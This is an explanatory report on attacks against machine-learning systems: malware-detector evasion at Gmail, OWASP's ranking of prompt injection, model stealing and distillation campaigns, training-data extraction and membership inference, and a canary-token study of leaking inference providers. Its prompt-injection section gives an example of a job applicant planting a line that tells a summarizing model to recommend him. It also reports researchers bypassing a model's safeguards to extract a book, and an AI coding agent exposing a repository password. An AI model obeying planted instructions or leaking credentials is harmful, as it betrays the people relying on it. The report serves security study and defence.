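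The 90% refers to misidentified files, not to malware delivered. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues got permission from Gmail's team and sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs missed and removed its .pdf extension, though removing the extension could make a recipient less likely to open the file. This one delivery proves that the attack was possible, but a single test can't establish a success rate for the full system.

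Adversarial training, the standard academic defence, did poorly. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still worked, and attackers could make those changes because a malicious file doesn't have to look like the original.

Google instead adopted a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many, because more scrambling would have reduced the model's accuracy too much. Nasr and colleagues then simulated an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

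The new defence does not protect against someone who obtains the key and the weights, and an attacker who can make many queries might still get through. Google turned much of an evasion problem into one of keeping a secret, which companies already know how to work on. The case supports companies' habit of guarding the model first. It also weakens the claim that real attackers always have an easier option, since that was untrue for Gmail while the weights were public. But the Gmail work was authorized research, and Nasr and colleagues say that very few actual adversaries have used gradients to harm a production system.

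### Prompt injection

Nasr and colleagues had adapted their attack from one on language models, which uses gradients to help find a string of characters that makes a model misbehave. Attackers of language models seldom need gradients, because they can use prompt injection and write their instructions in plain English. Practitioners now rank prompt injection above all other attacks on language models.

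The ranking comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. It released its third list for applications built on language models on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection came first, as it had in both earlier versions, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

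SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full order:

| Rank | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Excessive agency (a system that can do more than it should) |
| 4 | Supply chain |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Misinformation |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
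| 10 | Improper output handling |

Leaked data ranks high on OWASP's list, as it did when Grosse and colleagues let people answer in their own words. The supply chain got no votes in 2020, when poisoning came first, but it now ranks just ahead of poisoning. Neither model theft nor small perturbations have a separate category. The 2020 ranking and OWASP's are not directly comparable, because OWASP's covers only language-model applications and includes failures that need no attacker, such as misinformation.

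OWASP based about 75% of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and 25% on incident data, according to the news site TechFeed. The data came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The security vendor Invicti (2026) notes that this was the first edition to use such data and that the vote and the data disagreed in places. Prompt injection's first place is therefore still based mostly on opinion, as poisoning's was in 2020, although IBM's 2026 report shows that prompt injection has caused losses at some organizations.

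Suppose a company uses a language model to summarize job applications, and one applicant adds a line telling the model to recommend him. This resembles evasion because he leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input at the time of use. His motive also has a precedent in one of the incidents reported by the 139 practitioners, in which users spammed a recruitment system.

The applicant has no original document to stay close to and can write as much as he likes, so a limit ε on the size of the change has no meaning. He doesn't need the model's weights or any mathematics, and if the first wording fails he can try another. Gilmer and colleagues described several kinds of attacker, and he most resembles the spammer, who can send anything that carries his message.

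The possible harm also differs. A fooled image classifier returns a wrong label, and the consequences depend on the software that uses it, whereas a language model that can read files and send emails may carry out the attacker's instructions itself. This probably explains much of the difference in rank. Companies connect these models to both outside text and useful tools, so an attacker can put instructions in the text and have the model use the tools to carry them out.

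### Whether the research prepared anyone for this

Researchers studying adversarial perturbations arguably foresaw prompt injection. They had warned for years that a model that performs well on ordinary inputs may fail badly on inputs an attacker chooses. They had also shown that attacks often transfer between models and that defences tend to look stronger than they are. The method used against Magika moved from language models to malware detection with little change, so the techniques were evidently general.

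The case that researchers studied the wrong attack rests on their defences, most of which assumed a small ε, a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Prompt injection has no such limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that progress had been slow even on small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem. They consider the problems of language models less clearly defined and harder to solve. A slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, but it is much less obvious which instructions in a long email a model should follow.

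Current advice to companies draws more on ordinary security than on efforts to make models robust. TechFeed reports that Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who lead OWASP's project, recommend building systems that limit the damage from a compromised model instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Raff and colleagues gave much the same advice about classifiers three years earlier.

The second argument is stronger when applied to defences. The research did anticipate this kind of attack, but work on spam filters had already done so by 2004, before small perturbations became the main subject. The later work mostly added better attacks and a well-founded distrust of defences. That distrust has practical value. If a decade of effort could not solve the version of the problem with a small ε and a known correct answer, a company would be unwise to give a language model access to its email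 and files in the hope that someone will soon make prompt injection impossible.

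## Model theft from prediction queries to distillation campaigns

Six of the 28 organizations that Microsoft interviewed in 2020 chose model stealing as the attack that would affect them most. The term covers very different acts. Researchers have shown that someone can calculate a simple model's weights from its answers. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and AI companies accuse competitors of doing it on an enormous scale. An intruder or a careless insider can also copy the weights file, which gives away the most, though few such cases have become public.

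### Calculating the weights from the answers

For some models, the theft takes only school algebra, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). A logistic model, a type that lenders have long used to score loan applications, adds a constant b to the weighted sum of the features, w·x, and converts the total into a confidence p between 0 and 1. Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion:

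log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose the input x and can calculate the left side from the answer, so each query gives one linear equation for the unknown weights and constant. With three features there are four unknowns, and four queries are enough. Suppose a lender's model returns these (invented) confidences:

| Input sent | Confidence returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
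|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | First weight = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.018 | −4.0 | Second weight = −4 − (−1) = −3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | Third weight = −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

The attacker now has the lender's whole model. Copying a model with 100 features would take 101 queries. Rounding the confidences to two decimals would hardly help the lender, since the attacker would estimate the second weight as −2.9 instead of −3.

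Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic models and decision trees hosted on the commercial services Amazon Machine Learning and BigML. The attacks took between 650 and 4,013 queries, and the slowest took about 35 minutes.

A service that returns only "yes" or "no" is harder to copy because the attacker has to search for inputs at which the answer flips, where w·x + b must be zero. Each of these inputs also gives an equation, but finding one takes many queries. The equations reveal the weights only up to a common factor, but the attacker doesn't need that factor to reproduce the model's decisions. Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding confidence values still left models open to potentially harmful copying.

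A large language model has billions of weights and is far from linear, so nobody can solve for all of them this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one part, the final layer, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The final layer is a large table of weights that the model uses to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible next one. The model calculates these tens of thousands of scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers.

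If a model calculated three scores from two internal numbers, all its sets of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and a few answers would be enough to identify it. The same is true in more dimensions. OpenAI's Ada model had 1,024 internal numbers at this stage, so after 1,024 independent sets of scores, every further set was a weighted sum of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues could therefore work out how many internal numbers Ada had, which OpenAI had not published.

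They could also recover the final layer, except for one ambiguity. Mixing the internal numbers together and adjusting the layer's weights to compensate gives the same scores, so they couldn't tell from the answers which version the model uses.

Recovering the final layers of Ada and another OpenAI model, Babbage, cost less than $20 in total. For the more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team determined the number of internal values and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for instance, stopped customers' adjustments to the scores from changing the probabilities it returned, an effect the attack had relied on.

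These prices cover only the final layer, which can't answer questions by itself. The rest of the model stayed hidden. A bank's simple credit model is much easier to copy exactly than a leading language model.

### Millions of questions to Claude and Gemini

A competitor can use distillation to get much of the benefit of stealing a model without knowing any of its weights. The competitor still needs its own computers and engineers, and the resulting model has different weights and reproduces some of the original's abilities.

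Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google did not say who ran the campaign, but it blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts in general. It had seen no direct attacks on frontier models (the most capable ones) by the state-backed hacking groups it tracked in 2025.

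Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named three Chinese companies eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the numbers were much larger:

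| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
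| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |

The September totals cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily average of about 860,000 exchanges is more than half of Alibaba's 1.6 million.

The totals also overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may only have served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

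Researchers studying model stealing have often assumed that attackers can make far more queries than most companies allow. These campaigns got around such limits by spreading queries across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges reported in February come to about 670 per account. OpenAI saw the same pattern in a campaign it stopped in July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Over two days, it recorded 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a limit on each account would hardly have affected the campaign.

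The US government made similar accusations. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote to federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a more detailed advisory about American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness."

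### Defences that make copying more expensive

The agencies want AI companies to look for customer activity that doesn't resemble normal human use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs such as accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach maximum use almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and more sharing of evidence, because a campaign spread across several providers can look harmless to each one.

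Some of the agencies' other recommendations make the answers less useful for training. A provider can vary the style of its answers, show less reasoning or quietly give a suspect a weaker model. It can also add controlled noise to its outputs, though more noise makes the model less accurate. An honest customer with unusual habits may get worse answers and never learn why. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which protects their tests but doesn't help ordinary customers.

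Anthropic bans accounts and blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more useful to a rival because a student model can learn from the intermediate steps as well as from the answer.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, released on 20 November 2026, reports an internal test of how well its models protect this reasoning. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against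 Unauthorised Attacks*. The test used six attacking models, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

This is a big improvement, but the test was OpenAI's own, and human attackers may find methods that its automated attackers did not. Even at 0.2%, a million attempts would produce about 2,000 successes, compared with 540,000 before. Attackers would also need enough accounts to keep going after that many failures, and OpenAI says it has been taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

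A rival can also learn from the answers that every customer sees, which the test didn't cover. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either a teacher model's exact reasoning or the summaries that users normally see. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the student trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets. Hiding the reasoning probably slows some copying, but it's far from a complete defence.

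Some training material never passes through a suspicious account. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this is hard to prevent when the conversations came from legitimate users.

### How far to believe the accusations

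Nearly all of this evidence comes from parties with something to gain. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for US controls on exports of advanced chips. It claimed that the Chinese progress that seemed to show the controls were failing depended significantly on American models. Google's report describes threats to the company's own products, and Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) says the report presents Google as both victim and hero. The three agencies describe the campaigns as a threat to American technological leadership, and their government's policy is to protect that leadership.

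China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek had answered an earlier suspicion during peer review of its paper on the reasoning model R1, which *Nature* published in 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written text. That answer doesn't cover the campaigns reported in 2026.

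The evidence is much better for some accusations than for others. Anthropic says it linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check any of this without the logs, but Anthropic at least explains specifically how it reached its conclusion. OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July campaign but published no technical evidence. It told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

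The companies' counts of traffic on their own servers are probably the most reliable part of the evidence. It is much harder to know how far this traffic explains the Chinese models' abilities. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. But a company could send millions of requests and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers, or it could gain a lot from relatively few requests. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, so the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first report would not be trivial if they were well chosen. A convincing answer would require training the same model with and without the copied material, and only the accused companies could do that.

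### An advisory with impossible dates

The advisory contains an error that anyone with a calendar can find. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled data from twelve American models to train R1 and V3, its general-purpose model. Most of the twelve did not exist when the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek later released new versions under both names, which helps, but only partly:

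| DeepSeek release | Date | Models on the advisory's list that had newly become available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(The advisory also lists "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI sold no models under exactly those names.)

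If "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, every model in the table could have contributed to some version of it, but the stated period would still be wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by the middle of the year. These three models and Grok 4 also could not have helped train either version of R1 in the table. Most likely, someone merged evidence from different campaigns under two familiar names and kept a date range that fitted only some of it. That would be careless, but it doesn't mean the campaigns never happened.

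The dates matter more for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the first V3, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models in the table that could have supplied such data. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Microsoft had seen accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI in the autumn of 2024, which gives some independent support for early activity. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and not earlier research and experiments, so anyone who took it for the full cost had misread it.

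The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence, so training on that model's answers is hard to describe as theft.

### Breach of contract, or theft

Google calls unauthorized distillation "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large American AI companies, is more careful. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the practice often breaches a developer's terms of use or licence. Breaking a contract isn't normally theft, and the original owner still has the model.

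The companies would have a stronger case if they could show theft of a trade secret. Under US federal law, misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain one, so thousands of accounts under false names could count against the accused. But reverse engineering is not improper under the same law, and a defendant could argue that answers sold to any paying customer were never secret. The hidden reasoning is probably a better candidate for a secret, because providers withhold it. Some of the conduct Anthropic describes, particularly the use of stolen credit cards and stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model), would be criminal regardless of how a court ruled on distillation.

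Critics also question whether these companies are in a position to complain. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their models on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own. These practices don't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts, but they make it harder to distinguish theft from ordinary practice.

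### Stealing secrets and leaking weights

Someone who copies the weights file doesn't need to query the model or train a student model. They can run the original exactly as its owner does, without the owner's monitoring or account bans. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats industrial espionage and distillation as separate routes for this kind of technology transfer. The defences also differ, because query limits don't stop an employee with a password from copying the weights.

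In the clearest court case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The documents described Google's specialized AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. They could help a competitor build the infrastructure for training a large model, but they did not include the weights of a trained model.

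The best-known leak involved model weights but did not require a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights of all four. The download did not include Meta's training data, but the models could run without it. Meta could no longer control who used the models, and banning an account would not have recovered the weights.

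A company that wants to protect its model therefore has to guard against employees and trusted partners as well as strangers who send queries. Neither Ding's theft nor the LLaMA leak would strictly have counted as model stealing on Microsoft's 2020 list.

### Whether the 2020 respondents were right

The respondents who chose model stealing had noticed a real threat several years before it became a diplomatic dispute. But the recorded victims are companies that sell access to some of the world's most capable models. The retailer that Microsoft interviewed in 2020 worried that someone might reverse engineer its algorithm, and the distillation reports don't show this happening to a retailer or a bank.

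Google thinks a competitor could copy a company's model to make a rival product, and its February report gives the example of a model tuned for financial analysis. The Decoder reports that John Hultquist, a security head at Google, has also warned that smaller companies with their own models face the same risk, particularly if they trained them on sensitive business data. Google sells cloud security, and neither warning describes an actual incident.

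The retailer's concern is technically sound, since a small model that returns exact confidences is the easiest kind to copy. It is less clear whether anyone would want to. An AI company can use Claude's answers about programming in almost any product, but a model that predicts what one shop's customers will buy next may be of little use to a shop with different customers and stock. A criminal, however, could copy a fraud detector to practise evading it, and a competitor might find a pricing model worth copying. Companies with such models have good reason to limit queries and return no more detail than their customers need.

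The 2026 record shows that frontier developers were right to fear model theft, while the retailer's fear remains plausible but largely unproven. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because a retailer could easily miss copying that even frontier developers' dedicated teams find hard to detect.

The ordinary companies in Anthropic's September report lost API keys and internal information rather than models. Resellers used keys stolen from some of them to reach Claude. At other companies, employees typed internal code, passwords and company plans into what they thought was a Chinese model, but the service passed their input to Claude without disclosing it.

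## Leaks of training data and of what users type in

In the 2020 interviews, model inversion and membership inference, which recover private data by querying a model, got seven votes in total. Organizations have since lost a lot of private data through AI products, but in almost every documented case it came from a log, a storage account or something an employee typed, rather than from the model itself. But the attacks on the 2020 list do work in research, and language models released since then still repeat parts of their training data.

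### How a model gives away its training data

A model can lower its training loss by learning general patterns or by memorizing particular examples. A phone number follows no pattern, so a language model can predict its last digits only if it has memorized them. Someone who types the words that came before the number in the training data may then get the model to output the number.

A language model cannot memorize all of its training data. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could therefore store about 3.6 gigabytes, while models of that size commonly train on tens of terabytes of text. Text that appears many times in the training data is much more likely to be memorized than text that appears once.

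Membership inference also exploits the difference between examples a model has trained on and examples it hasn't. The simplest test is whether the model's loss on a record is unusually low. But some records are easy for any model, so a better attack, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) by Carlini, Chien and colleagues, compares two explanations:

Λ = p(observed loss | the record was in the training data) / p(observed loss | it was not)

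The attacker estimates the two probabilities by training many models, some with the record and some without. Suppose the target's loss on the record is 0.2. If the attacker's models average 0.2 with the record and 0.9 without it, the record was probably in the training data. If they average 0.2 with it and 0.25 without it, the target's low loss is very weak evidence that the record was in the training data.

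Even a good attack can be wrong most of the time when few of the candidates are members. Take the insurer from the first section, who wants to find out which of 10,000 applicants were patients of an HIV clinic, and suppose that 100 were. The attack has a true-positive rate of 10%, meaning that it flags a tenth of the members, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. It flags 10 patients and 99 other people, so a flag is right about 9% of the time:

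| Members among 10,000 candidates | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Researchers usually test attacks on an even mix of members and non-members, as in the top row, where the same attack looks excellent. In the middle row, the insurer misses 90 of the 100 patients. He would need to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1% for half of his flags to be right. An unscrupulous insurer might still use the results, since a flag raises the chance that an applicant was a patient from 1% to 9%. He would then mistreat 99 people who had never been to the clinic.

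The attack is weaker still against large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because such models are trained on most of their text only about once. Hayes and colleagues (2025) then tried the stronger method, which uses many comparison models, on language models with up to a billion weights. In realistic settings, their attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

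Model inversion starts from a label instead of a record. The attacker searches for the input x that gives the model the most confidence in label y:

maximize f_y(x) over x

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Starting from a person's name, they produced a blurred portrait, and the best of the crowd workers they hired could use such portraits to pick the right person from a line-up up to 95% of the time. The method recovers a typical input for the label, not a particular photograph. This invades privacy when each label is a person, as in an office's face-recognition system, but not when the label is something like "cat".

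### What researchers have extracted from language models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that an attacker can recover training text without already having a record or a label. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate 600,000 pieces of text and used membership-inference tests to pick out those most likely to be copied from the training data. Of the 1,800 they checked, 604 were copies of training text, and 78 of those contained people's names or contact details. GPT-2 had trained on public web pages, so none of this was secret, but the same method would work on a model trained on private email.

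Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues described an attack on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat one word forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes stopped and produced training text instead, including real people's contact details. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 and estimated that they could extract far more with a bigger budget. Training ChatGPT to be an assistant had evidently hidden the memorized text without removing it.

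Researchers have recently extracted much longer passages. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% and Grok 3 reproduced 70% without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

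These results matter more for copyright than for a bank's customer records, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, whereas a customer's account number may appear in the training data once or not at all. The risk to customer records is probably higher when a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small collection of the company's own documents), because the model is usually trained on that collection several times.

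Differential privacy is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It caps each example's influence during training and adds random noise, so that removing any one example would barely change the probability of producing a given model. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight language model released in 2025, and found no detectable memorization in its tests. But the protection made the model less capable, as adversarial training also does. Google put its abilities at roughly the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

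### How companies lost data in practice

In March 2023, within weeks of getting permission to use ChatGPT, engineers at Samsung's semiconductor business pasted confidential material into it, according to Korean press reports. One wanted help with faulty source code, another with improving a program that identified defective equipment, and a third with producing minutes of a recorded meeting. Samsung banned such tools on company devices soon afterwards, partly because it couldn't retrieve or delete data on outside servers. The engineers had disclosed the material to an outside company, but no one has shown that ChatGPT repeated any of it to another user.

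An Amazon lawyer warned colleagues in January 2023 that she had seen ChatGPT give answers closely matching internal material, Business Insider reported. But ChatGPT had been public for only about two months and had learned mostly from text written before late 2021, so the answers probably didn't come from text that employees had recently pasted into it. Similar public material is a more likely source.

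In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a download link that should have opened one folder but opened the whole storage account. The security company Wiz found in 2023 that the account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed. The files were stored alongside AI models, but anyone could have downloaded them without running a model.

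In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. Its more than one million log entries included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Smaller companies often make the same mistake. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an open server at Vyro AI, a maker of popular chatbot and image apps, that exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs. The logs contained users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in, which an intruder could have used to take over accounts. In all of these server cases, security researchers were the first to announce the exposure, but nobody knows whether anyone else had found the data before them.

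A leak at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closer to the attacks on the 2020 list. An employee left a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private models, some of them apparently fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone who found it could have tried to extract the companies' data through the models' answers, though such an attack would have depended on the employee's ordinary mistake with the key. KrebsOnSecurity reports no sign that anyone tried.

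At least one public chatbot has passed on private messages. In late 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot built from conversations that people had uploaded to its relationship-advice app. Users noticed that it gave out what looked like real names and addresses, and the country's privacy regulator fined the company in 2021. Lee Luda picked its replies from a database of about 100 million stored messages, so the leak came mostly from a failure to clean that database, not from memorization in a model's weights, though the difference probably mattered little to the people whose messages it repeated.

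### Two million prompts with bait in them

People discovered most of these cases by accident, but HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, looked for leaks systematically. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that he and his team sent AI services two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. They found breaches at three providers, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings.

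The companies involved were mostly inference providers, which run models on their own computers for other businesses. Many customers reach them through a router such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models under one account and passes each request to a provider. A prompt may therefore go through several companies the customer has never heard of.

The bait included web links, passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service AWS. The AWS keys belonged to empty accounts, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains. Moore sent each secret to only one provider, in a single request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. If anyone used a secret, he knew which prompt had contained it and which provider he had sent it to.

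The worst breach involved a couple of hundred stolen AWS keys. *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* (Cybernews) reports that thieves tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense, and created their own users so they could return. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Dragos* that none of the three providers knew of the intrusions until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest dated from mid-July.

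UA.News reports that a provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. No model could have memorized or repeated those requests, so someone must have copied them where they entered the provider's system.

Other secrets leaked without a break-in. Moore sent the same request to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used. Some resellers had evidently logged customers' prompts with standard tools, and the prompts had reached people who tried the credentials in them.

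He also tested "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts or answers after processing them. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models from July to October. The share was about two-thirds among prompts marked as private, so the setting apparently gave no protection there. Prompts sent through some American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. Someone in China opened one link 24 days after its only use, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

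On 22 November OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the access points for particular models), some of them as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and it did not name the three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but OpenRouter lists those companies only as having published their own security notices. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* also notes that nothing official links them to the removals.

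The notices themselves are useful because they give causes. ENTER.CO summarizes them:

| Provider | What it says happened |
|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a password for a code repository, and an outsider downloaded stored prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was processing requests in October, possibly with access until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself from May to November |

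All three are familiar kinds of failure, and none involves a model's answers.

### What the bait can and cannot prove

A stranger could not have guessed these secrets, so each use shows that a person or program outside Moore's team had read the prompt or received its contents. When someone logs in with a stolen key and adds a hidden user, the intent is also clear. A visit to a link is weaker evidence, because an automatic abuse scanner might open it, or a model with web access might while composing its answer, although neither explains a visit 24 days later well. A visit also does not show that the laboratory trained a model on the prompt.

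The study doesn't measure how often ordinary customers lose data. A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about 0.01%, but that isn't the risk per prompt, because only some of the prompts went to the breached provider and only some contained AWS keys. There were also probably more stolen prompts than alarms, because a thief who copies a business plan has no password to try, and one who suspects a trap will leave the key alone. Dragos thinks thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since those went through the same systems as the bait. That inference is reasonable, but the bait could not confirm it directly.

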